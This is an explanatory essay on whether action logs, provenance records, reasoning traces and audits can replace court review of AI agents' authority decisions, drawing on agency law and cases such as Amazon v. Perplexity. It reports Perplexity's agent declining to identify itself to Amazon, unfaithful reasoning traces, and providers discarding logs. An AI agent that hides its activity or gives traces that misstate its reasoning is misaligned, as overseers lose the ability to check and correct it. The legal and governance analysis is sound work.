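# Decision logs and audit trails as a substitute for court review of AI agents' authority calls

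## Authority, courts and records

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision of each step. These tasks may include reading email, searching files, placing orders and sending messages. Users give the agent some of their own power to act, so it must decide, often many times an hour, whether it may take a particular step and on whose instruction. Each such decision is an *authority call*. When a human employee or broker gets one wrong, the people affected can go to court. Researchers and lawyers have proposed that detailed records of an agent's actions, together with later audit, should partly replace court review. How far they can do so depends on what a court contributes to such a dispute and what information the agent had when it acted.

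Suppose a firm that sells machine parts lets an agent handle its office email. A message under the sales director's name asks the agent to send an attached price offer to a buyer at another company before five o'clock that day. The name and address look right, and the firm has told the agent to help its directors with their correspondence. But the agent has never sent prices outside the firm, and nobody has told it whether it may. It can send the offer, refuse, or ask someone. If it sends the offer and the message turns out to be forged, or the director had no authority to set those prices, somebody will bear a loss.

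### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Between people, the law of agency governs cases like this. Its standard American statement is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not binding, but courts and legislatures rely on it heavily. It describes a relationship to which both parties consent. A *principal* wants someone to act on their behalf and under their control, and an *agent* agrees to do so. In the example, the firm is in the principal's position, the software is in the agent's, and the buyer is what lawyers call a third party.

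*Actual authority* is the permission that the principal gave the agent, expressly or by implication. Much of it is implied, because no instruction covers everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to spend up to $100 and make sure an overnight parcel arrives by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the agent picks the courier because the postal service has recently been unreliable, she has probably stayed within her authority. If she spends $150, she has probably exceeded it and may owe the extra $50 herself. The test is what the agent could reasonably understand the principal to want when she acts.

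Under this test, the agent had actual authority to make the price offer if the director wrote the message and had the power to set prices. If a forger wrote it, the firm gave no instruction about this offer. Any authority would have to come from the earlier, general instruction to help the directors, read as a reasonable agent would have read it that afternoon.

Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal can be bound by an act it never permitted if its own conduct led a third party reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. Riedl and Desai mention ordinary signs of permission such as a title like vice-president of operations, a business card, an email signature, or a purchase order with the agent's name on it. The principal controls these signs, so it bears the risk that they mislead. A buyer who has dealt with the firm's email agent for months, with the firm's knowledge,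 might hold the firm to the agent's prices even though nobody there approved them. But if the prices are a tenth of the usual level, the buyer has reason to enquire first, and weakens his case if he does not.

The principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, in words or by conduct. Lawyers call this *ratification*, and it gives the act the same effect as if the principal had permitted it from the start. If the firm discovers the offer, likes the sale and ships the parts, it can hardly complain later that the agent had no right to make the offer. The records the agent made when it sent the offer cannot contain this approval, which came later.

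### How a court settles the dispute

The English case *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties (Mangal) Ltd*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1964, shows how these ideas work when the parties disagree. Two architects sued a property company for their fees. The company had four directors, and its articles of association (its internal constitution) required all four for a valid board meeting, but one of them never attended. Another, Shiv Kumar Kapoor, acted as managing director, although the board had never appointed him. After a plan to resell the company's land in Berkshire fell through, he hired the architects to work on its development. They did the work, but the company refused to pay, arguing that Kapoor had no authority to hire them.

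The county court judge found that the board had known what Kapoor was doing and had let him do it. On appeal, Lord Justice Diplock explained why this was enough. An agent's actual authority is a private matter between agent and principal, and an outsider can hardly ever inspect it, so he has to rely on what the principal says and does. Diplock set out four conditions for holding a company to a contract that its agent had no authority to make. Someone must have represented to the outsider that the agent had authority. The representation must have come from someone with actual authority to manage the relevant business. The outsider must have relied on it. The company's constitution must not have ruled out either the contract or the delegation. Kapoor could not have met the second condition by vouching for himself, but the board's silence while he openly acted as managing director counted as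 a representation by the board, so the company had to pay.

A court that decides such a case performs five functions, and each is a yardstick for anything that might take the court's place.

| Function of the court | *Freeman and Lockyer* | The price offer |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the facts | The board knew of Kapoor's dealings and permitted them | Who wrote the message, and what had the firm told the agent? |
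| Interprets the authority | Hiring architects was the kind of thing a director in that role usually does | Did helping with correspondence include sending prices? |
| Assigns responsibility | The company answered for Kapoor's contract | Does the firm answer for the offer, or the director, or the agent's supplier? |
| Moves the loss | The company paid the architects | Who pays if the buyer insists on the prices? |
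| Gives reasons that guide later cases | Diplock's four conditions | What should firms do about the next such message? |

Diplock needed no new facts on appeal and worked out what followed from the county court's findings. Even a file of every letter Kapoor wrote would not have settled whether the board's silence amounted to a representation, and the money depended on that question. The decisive fact was how the other directors had acted, which a diary Kapoor kept of his own actions could easily have omitted.

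The judgment also came long after Kapoor had hired the architects and they had drawn their plans, as is normal for court judgments. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a comment in the Restatement that even an agent with detailed and clear instructions "must decide what to do at the time the agent takes action". A human agent in doubt can ask the principal, and sometimes has a duty to, but Kolt notes that a principal who must answer every question has gained little by delegating. An AI agent is in the same position and acts faster. It makes its authority call before any of the five functions can operate.

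### The rules agents apply in the moment

An AI agent has rules from the company that trained its model. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "chain of command" as central to the Model Spec. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, which determines which one applies when OpenAI, the developer of a product and the product's user want different things. The details of the scheme have changed. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version, which ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and the remaining guidelines. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a reference page from the University of California, San Francisco, links to the version of 18 December 2025 and lists the levels as root, system, developer and user, with OpenAI's basic rules at the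 root.

Under the chain of command in the October 2025 text, the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer, partial answer (OpenAI, 2025). When instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in the missing details itself while taking care over real-world side effects. This comes close to what lawyers call implied authority.

An unverified claim of authority is hard to place in a ranking of sources. If an instruction's rank depends on its source, a user who types that he is the developer still ranks as a user. This rule handles claims of higher rank made through a channel of known rank. It helps less with the price offer, where the sender's identity is in doubt.

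Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and conduct that the company trains its Claude models towards. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic; operators, the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude; and users. The term is wider here than in agency law, since Anthropic is a principal even when Claude is not working on its behalf, as when Claude answers a machine-parts firm's email. Claude should trust principals in roughly the order listed, but users have some protections that operators cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. A party's rank depends on its role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes to Claude as an ordinary user counts as a user.

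Everything else that reaches the model, including documents, search results and the output of other software, has no authority of its own. In Anthropic's example, which closely resembles the price offer, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should treat their presence as information when deciding what to do based on what its principals want. The same rule applies among agents. If one copy of Claude directs several others, it acts as their operator or user, but it should treat whatever they send back only as information.

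Anthropic says Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company, partly because people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate the model. If a request to pause or stop genuinely comes from Anthropic, Claude should comply even when it disagrees, since stopping rarely does harm. Operators can settle some questions of trust beforehand, for instance by telling Claude to believe users' claims about their occupation. The more harm an operator's instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

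Under these rules, the office agent should treat the director's email as material to read, not as a command. The firm's standing instruction does have authority, so the agent must decide whether it covers sending prices in response to an email like this one. Diplock's second condition is similar, in that Kapoor could not create authority by claiming to have it. But the judge in Kapoor's case could hear witnesses before deciding who had known and permitted what, while the agent has the text of the message, whatever its software reveals about the sender, and the option of asking. The rules also describe what training aims for, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of that, so someone would have to investigate later whether an agent followed them in a particular case.

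### Four kinds of material

That later investigation requires a record of what the agent did. Kolt points out that software has an advantage over human agents here, because developers can build it to record its activities automatically and in detail. The proposals involve three kinds of record and a way to examine them.

An *action log* records which tools the agent called, with what inputs, when, and with what result. For the price offer, it would contain the time of sending, the buyer's address, the file name and the mail server's reply. Such a log can establish whether the offer was sent, but it doesn't have to record why the agent thought it had permission.

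A *provenance record* shows where an instruction or permission came from and how it reached the agent. Here it would identify the account that sent the director's message, the route the message took, and the standing instruction the agent was working under. It may also point to a *grant*, a permission that a system other than the agent issued and recorded. Of the three records, this one is the most directly relevant to an authority call, since a forged message and a real one can lead to identical entries in an action log.

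The *reasoning trace* is the text that a model produces on the way to an answer or an action. The agent might have written there, for example, that the director often sends such requests and that the deadline is close. Investigators would like to have an equivalent record for a human employee. Kolt cautions that the text may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision, which researchers discuss as the problem of *faithfulness*, and that it can run to thousands of words for a single action, more than a user can follow. An explanation that the model gives when questioned after the act is separate from the trace.

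*Audit* means that people or other software examine these records, either continuously or after something has gone wrong. Kolt doubts that people can do this alone, because agents work too fast and in too many places, and someone who checked every step would lose the benefit of having an agent. Supervising software can keep up, but it can fail in the same ways as the software it supervises. Developers also control outside auditors' access to the models and their training data, so Kolt favours proposals to give auditors more access to both. Kolt adds that even good monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them.

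### How far agency law fits software

The value of records as evidence depends on which legal questions they should help answer, and legal scholars disagree about this. Under the Restatement, an agent must consent to the role and must be a person, a category that includes companies and governments but not computer programs. Scholars accept that software therefore does not qualify, but they dispute how much of agency law is still useful.

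Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a lawyer, are the most hopeful. They see the law of implied authority and the technical work on *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as two answers to the same problem, that no one can write down every limit in advance. They think developers should borrow more from the law, above all the duty of loyalty to the principal and the practice of telling third parties who the agent's principal is. They expect that courts may draw on agency law in disputes over online purchases and may treat companies more favorably if they adopted good practices early. They concede that software, unlike a human agent, is not liable for exceeding its authority. A human agent who does so can owe money to her principal, and also to the third party, because the law treats her as having guaranteed that she had authority.

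Kolt uses agency law mainly to diagnose real problems with AI agents: they have information their principals lack, receive ambiguous instructions, may serve someone else's interests, and may delegate to further agents. The usual remedies suit AI agents less well, because bonuses and penalties work on people who care about money, freedom or reputation. A developer could in principle build an agent that cared about its own funds, but that agent would then have a conflict of interest with its principal, which is the problem agency law exists to control. Many failures also come from incompetence in unfamiliar situations, which incentives can't fix.

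*Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper submitted to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, takes the most sceptical view. It argues that AI systems cannot make agreements, own property or lose a licence, and that granting them legal personality would not solve the problem. The company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user all steer the same system, so it cannot give any of them undivided loyalty. On this view, the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service. That company should be responsible for everything its software does, but it can use its terms of service to limit its obligations.

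Two of the paper's objections concern records. A provider that fears liability may discard its logs or scatter them among separate units. It may also ask users to approve an agent's actions afterwards, so that a harmful result looks like the user's own decision. Both are predictions about incentives, and the paper does not measure how often providers do either. They are plausible because the company best placed to keep the records will often have the most to lose from them. The paper also gives a strong reason for wanting records. Without internal logs and the developer's instructions to the model, an outsider cannot tell whether a harmful act came from poor testing, a risk the provider knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse.

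For authority calls, the three positions are closer than they first appear. The questions of interpretation still apply fairly well when the agent is software. A judge can ask what the firm communicated and what a competent agent could reasonably have understood by it. Kolt says it is unclear what an AI system "knows" or "should know", which seems to rule out a test that depends on the agent's reasonable belief. But the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Kolt cites, argue that courts can hold systems without intentions to objective standards. If they are right, the provenance record will often matter more than the reasoning trace, because the judge needs to know what information the agent had, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

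The remedies carry over to AI agents much less well. The human agent who overspent on the parcel could pay the $50. The office agent has no money, so the cost of a mistaken price offer must fall on the firm, the agent's supplier, the buyer or the forger, if anyone can find him. Someone must still choose among them even when nobody disputes the log.

### Answerability and accountability

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each consequential decision have a named owner and leave a record before anyone acts on it. The record should cover who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The outcome goes in later. The paper is about control over advanced AI, chiefly AI companies' decisions about training and releasing their systems, but it extends its proposals to the standing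 instructions that agents carry out.

A decision log that names a person provides *answerability*, which means that someone can ask that person for an explanation. *Accountability* also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction, a remedy for the harm, a change in the organisation or, where warranted, a sanction.

In the case of the price offer, good records might identify the manager who wrote the standing instruction about directors' correspondence. She could then explain why she set no limit on prices. To get more than an explanation, the buyer and the firm need someone with power over the outcome. The firm can rewrite the instruction or discipline the manager, and a contract may require the agent's supplier to pay. If the parties cannot agree, the buyer still needs a court or another body whose decision binds the firm.

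Rosenbacke and colleagues also want reviewers to judge a decision by what was known when it was made, not by how it turned out. The record should make it possible to defend a reasonable decision that had a bad result. This standard is close to the legal test of what an agent could reasonably believe at the time, and it depends heavily on when entries are made. They warn that an objection recorded after the decision can show that someone listened to dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything. Similarly, if a firm records its approval after its agent has sent the prices, the approval may ratify the offer and so bind the firm to the sale, but it is not evidence that the agent had permission when it sent them.

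## What Amazon v. Perplexity settled about an agent's authority

Few courts have yet had to decide what an AI agent was allowed to do. In the most prominent American case, Amazon's customers let a shopping agent made by Perplexity into their accounts, and Amazon told Perplexity to keep it out. The parties disagreed about whose permission counted, the customers' or Amazon's, and the case involved no forged messages or misread instructions.

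### From the complaint to the injunction

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can look for a product in Amazon's store and help the user buy it. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Much of the dispute was about the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a browser uses to identify itself to a website. Disclosing the Assistant's activity in that string would have let Amazon block the agent, and Perplexity chose not to do so.

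On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

Amazon's main claim rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking statute. Under the provision Amazon chose, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information from a protected computer, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar Californian statute.

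On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court for Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Comet and any other Perplexity agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet, Search Engine Journal reported. Chesney delayed the order for a week. Before the week ended, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it for the duration of Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

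### Two permissions for one account

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that let people manage several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, which it used to send promotional messages. Facebook demanded that it stop and blocked its internet addresses, and Power switched to new ones. The court held that from then on Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The judges compared this to a bank that can ban a man for bringing in a shotgun, even if a friend has lent him the key to a safe deposit box there.

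Under agency law, a principal can give an agent only the powers she has herself. A customer may shop in her own account and may ask a friend to do it for her, but that doesn't mean she can let in someone the shop has turned away. An AI agent could therefore understand its user's wishes perfectly and still have no right to be on the site. AI companies also rank whose instructions their models should follow, and website owners aren't in those rankings. Under Anthropic's rules, a model would therefore treat a site's notice forbidding agents only as information to weigh.

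Even the best record of the user's instruction would therefore have settled only half of the question in March, when Judge Chesney accepted that the customers had consented but still ruled for Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the central issue as whether the user's consent was enough or the website's terms prevailed.

### How the appeal court decided who "accessed" Amazon

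At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously vacated the injunction. They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrode its customers' consent, because they stopped at an earlier element of the claim, which was whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

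Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, took the meaning of "access" from the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where it meant entering a computer system or a part of one. He then traced what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find an item. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is showing and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser. The browser, running on the user's computer, exchanges data with Amazon. No Perplexity computer contacts an Amazon one at any point. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's own expert had conceded this in the lower court.

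Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers played an active role by telling the Assistant where to go inside customers' accounts. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the panel classed the Assistant as a tool, "however advanced." By elimination, the user was the one who had entered Amazon's computers, with the tool's help.

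To distinguish *Power Ventures*, the judges noted that the 2016 court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorisation. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The later *Meta v. BrandTotal* concerned a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The panel thought the Assistant did more than passively collect data, so neither precedent fitted well.

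Two further considerations favoured Perplexity. The CFAA creates crimes as well as civil claims, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it in the defendant's favour (the *rule of lenity*). Amazon's reading could also make an ordinary customer an accomplice to a federal crime for asking the Assistant to buy something. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The state statute defines access more broadly, but liability under it also depends on who gains access or causes it. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, but customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it for that.

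### What the ruling left open

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", Smith wrote. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The panel also left aside tort claims, meaning claims for civil wrongs such as interference with property. A footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate customers' access through its terms of service. The judges left open the case of a company that controls its agent so closely that the company itself enters a website's servers. Because the appeal concerned an interim order, they ruled only on Amazon's likelihood of success on the evidence so far.

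This result is modest when measured against the five functions of a court, because the judges mainly gave reasons. The parties hardly disputed the decisive facts about the route. The judges interpreted a statute and did not need to determine how far any customer's permission extended. They attributed the act of access to the user, and no money changed hands.

The case still shows the limits of records, because two courts reached opposite results on the same technical facts. A complete action log from the user's computer would have recorded the screenshots, the instructions and the requests to Amazon. It could not have established that the source of those requests mattered more than Amazon's refusal, because that was a legal judgement. Until August, the only court to have made that judgement had decided the opposite.

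*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) argues that the appeal court's test will not last. Many agents now run on their provider's machines, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does with its own virtual computer, so where the software runs doesn't reliably show who is responsible. Wu would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the provider would be presumed to share the user's right to access the website, until the website's operator shows that the provider used the session for its own purposes, such as a commercial project the user never asked for.

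That test would make provenance records far more important than they were in August. The user's instruction defines the errand, and, as Wu concedes, the website's operator never sees it. Amazon could examine the requests that reached its servers, but to learn what the customer had asked for and what else Perplexity did with the session, it would need discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, notes that the records can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. Without a court order, the website's operator would have to rely on its opponent to hand over much of this material voluntarily.

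### Back in the district court

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

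This is an allegation, but any ruling that depends on a technical description is open to this kind of challenge. If records showed that requests sometimes went to Amazon from Perplexity's own machines, the August reasoning would not cover those requests. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on the new complaint on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. By 1 December the court had dismissed some claims and allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

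Meanwhile, Amazon had the same conflict with Meta. In September 2026 Meta introduced Muse, an agent that can shop for its users, and declined Amazon's request to be excluded. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Shoppers saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent's continued access broke the Conditions of Use to which Amazon's customers had agreed. The wording relies on contract, an argument that the August footnote had left open. Amazon also complained, much as it had about Comet, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing.

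### Two cases that went further

A much smaller dispute in Canada did shift a loss from a customer to a company. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

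In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, an online small-claims body, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The decision came on 14 February 2024, about fifteen months after the purchase. Moffatt had kept a screenshot that showed what the chatbot had told him, so the dispute was over who was responsible for it. Air Canada denied liability, and the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline owed customers reasonable care over what the site told them, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another.

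The chatbot in Moffatt's case gave him advice but took no action for him, so the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot was permitted to do. The case still shows that establishing facts and ordering a remedy are separate jobs, which proposals for audit tend to conflate. A single image established nearly all the facts, but it took a tribunal with power over Air Canada to order the airline to pay C$812.02.

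*Quoine v. B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, dealt with the harder question of what a program can be said to know. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using software. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and most of the usual orders disappeared. B2C2's program fell back on its programmer's preset emergency price of ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system automatically sold other customers' holdings to B2C2 at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

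Quoine argued that the trades were void because they rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No one at B2C2 had been watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose the programmer's, and asked what he knew or believed from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had set the emergency price to protect B2C2 when market data failed, and the judges did not find that he had meant to exploit another trader's error, so Quoine lost. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

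The majority could look back to the programmer because the software was *deterministic*. It always did the same thing given the same inputs, so his choices determined what it did. This works badly for an agent built on a language model. Nobody at the office agent's supplier considered whether it should send a price offer to this buyer. Mance's approach looks more useful for such agents because it is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose for AI.

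### What a judgment teaches people outside the case

William Landes and Richard Posner, in *Legal Precedent* (1976), treated past decisions as a stock of capital. Each decision gives people outside the case information they can use to arrange their affairs and settle their disputes. The stock depreciates as technology and business change, because old decisions fit new disputes less well and courts must make new ones. When the stock runs low, people are less sure of the law and litigate more, and the resulting decisions replenish it.

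The August ruling has already begun to provide such information. Two days after the decision, the law firm Cooley warned developers that agents carry more risk when they do not pass through the user's computer. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, concluded that companies should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Companies with no part in the case can now redesign their products accordingly. But this advice is about how to route traffic, and a developer could follow all of it without teaching its agent when a website's refusal should count. If Wu is right about where agents are heading, the ruling's guidance will also become outdated quickly.

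Owen Fiss made a different case for judgments in *Against Settlement* (1984). He objected to treating a lawsuit as a private quarrel and any agreement that ends it as a success. He argued that judges are public officials whose job is to explain the values in statutes and constitutions and give them force. When the parties settle, the court may never do this. Fiss also thought settlements often reflect the parties' resources, because a poorer claimant may need money at once or be unable to pay for litigation. His examples included civil rights cases, where the public stake is much clearer than in a dispute over online shopping. But whether a platform can overrule its customers' choice of agent also affects many people who will never be parties to a lawsuit about it.

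Organisations can also learn from being sued, whether or not a judge ever rules. Joanna Schwartz's *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) studied police departments that routinely examined the claims against them. The suits revealed allegations that had never come up through the departments' own complaint systems, and evidence gathered in litigation sometimes contained details that internal investigations had missed. Her earlier work found that many departments paid little attention to such material. *Introspection Through Litigation* (2015) extended her argument to other organisations, including hospitals.

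Much of the benefit Schwartz describes comes from an outsider with a grievance and the power to ask for documents. A plaintiff starts from what happened to her, whereas an internal log review starts from the events the company chose to record and the faults it thought to look for. The buyer in the price-offer case, for instance, might produce earlier messages from the agent that the firm had never thought to examine. But the learning depended on someone at the department reading the files, and a company could also make a habit of reading audit reports.

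### The cost of learning this way

Litigation is a slow and expensive way to learn what an agent is authorised to do. Amazon and Perplexity took nine months to get an appeal ruling on an interim order, and thirteen months after the complaint the district court was still deciding which claims could go ahead. An office agent can make thousands of authority calls in that time. The August ruling may add to the expense. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to examine closely what each provider does to help its users. Nobody yet knows how much help makes the provider the responsible party. He predicts inconsistent outcomes and high defence costs.

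Most lawsuits never produce a judgment on the disputed conduct. Marc Galanter, in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004), found that the share of American federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5 per cent in 1962 to 1.8 per cent in 2002. Judges can give reasons without a trial, as the Ninth Circuit did here, but the parties can still settle after an appeal. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ won a ruling from the same court in 2022 that collecting publicly available data did not breach the CFAA. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the district court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the parties then agreed to a judgment for LinkedIn with $500,000 in damages.

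The disputes that reach a judge are also unrepresentative. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that parties tend to settle when they agree on who would win, which leaves the courts with the doubtful cases. These cases help clarify the law where it is uncertain, but they provide little evidence of how often agents make ordinary mistakes. People with small losses also often don't sue. Moffatt pursued a few hundred dollars through a tribunal built for such claims, and many customers in his position would have given up after the airline refused.

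Audit does better on each of these points. An auditor can sample a thousand ordinary authority calls in a week, including those that harmed nobody and those whose victims never noticed. But an audit finding doesn't affect outsiders the way a court ruling does. Suppose an auditor finds that the office agent should have asked before it sent the prices. If the finding stays in a confidential report, no other firm learns from it, and the firm that paid for the report may ignore it.

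Private judges have little reason to write published opinions, as Landes and Posner explained in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979). The parties pay to have their own dispute resolved, while the guidance in a published opinion mostly benefits people who pay nothing. The parties may also prefer secrecy. The same holds for an auditor on contract to an AI company. For audit findings to work more like precedent, somebody would have to pay to publish the facts and the reasoning, with private details removed, and the auditor would need enough independence to find against its client. Companies would also have to follow the published findings or explain why a new case differs. A critic should be able to get a bad finding overturned, as Perplexity did with the March injunction.

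### Case collections and rules of interpretation for models

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving AI models something like case law directly. Its reasoning is that general principles leave hard situations open, and that lawyers and ethicists fill the gap by studying cases. The procedure begins with real questions that people might ask an AI system in a particular field. Experts in that field identify the features that should affect the answer. A language model varies those features to produce new cases, and members of the public judge what the system should do in each. Developers could use the results as precedents for the model, and communities could use them to debate what they want from it.

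The price offer would make a good starting case. Experts might say that the features that matter are whether the sender's identity is verified, how new the action is and how easily it can be undone. Varying these features would then show whether people want the agent to send the offer when, for example, the director's account is verified but the prices are half the usual level. Audit files could supply many such cases from actual use.

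*Case Repositories* describes a method but does not test whether it improves models' behavior. Some of the same researchers tried out the expert stage in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), where twenty legal experts discussed realistic requests for legal advice. Discussing concrete cases brought up considerations that broad principles would probably have missed, such as the user's circumstances and the type of question. The experts mostly wanted the AI to help people find the right questions and relevant information without giving a definite legal verdict. This is evidence that cases help people state what they want from a system, but not that a model would apply the lesson to a case it had not seen.

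*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines the principles that companies write for their AI models. These are in ordinary language, and two reasonable readers can apply the same principle differently. Legal systems limit this with appeals, amendments and *canons of construction*, the conventions judges use to read an unclear text. AI developers have no settled equivalent. One remedy the researchers built finds rules on which a panel of interpreters disagrees and rewrites them to reduce the disagreement. The other keeps the rule's wording and adds instructions for interpreting it, much as a canon does.

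They tested both on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset. Each remedy made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent. That would help with authority calls, since a firm can't plan around an agent that reads "help the directors with their correspondence" differently from one day to the next. But interpreters can agree on a bad reading. Judge Chesney's approach would have been consistent if applied uniformly, but the Ninth Circuit considered it wrong. The experiment also concerned conversations, where the model has the relevant text. A more consistent reading of the rule would not help the office agent determine who sent the director's message.

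A human broker may read about a judgment in the newspaper and be more careful the next day. But publishing an opinion, an audit finding or a collection of cases doesn't change the *weights* of a model already in service, which are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. A developer has to put the lesson into the training data, the written rules, the instructions that accompany each task or the software around the model, and then test whether the agent's conduct has changed. An agent that can search the web might come across the ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, but its developer would still have decided how much the agent relies on what it finds. A company that lost in court has a strong reason to do this work, while other companies' only reason is the worry that they might be sued next.

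## What records could prove that a person approved every email

The parties in *Amazon v. Perplexity* hardly disputed how the Assistant's requests travelled, so the judges could concentrate on the law. Many disputes about an office agent will instead depend on a simpler question of fact, whether anyone permitted what it did. Some firms answer that question in advance with a general assurance. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines one firm's assurance that "a person approves every external email" and works out what evidence would prove or disprove it. Zhao invented the firm and its records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case shows what an auditor could conclude from certain records, but not how many firms keep them.

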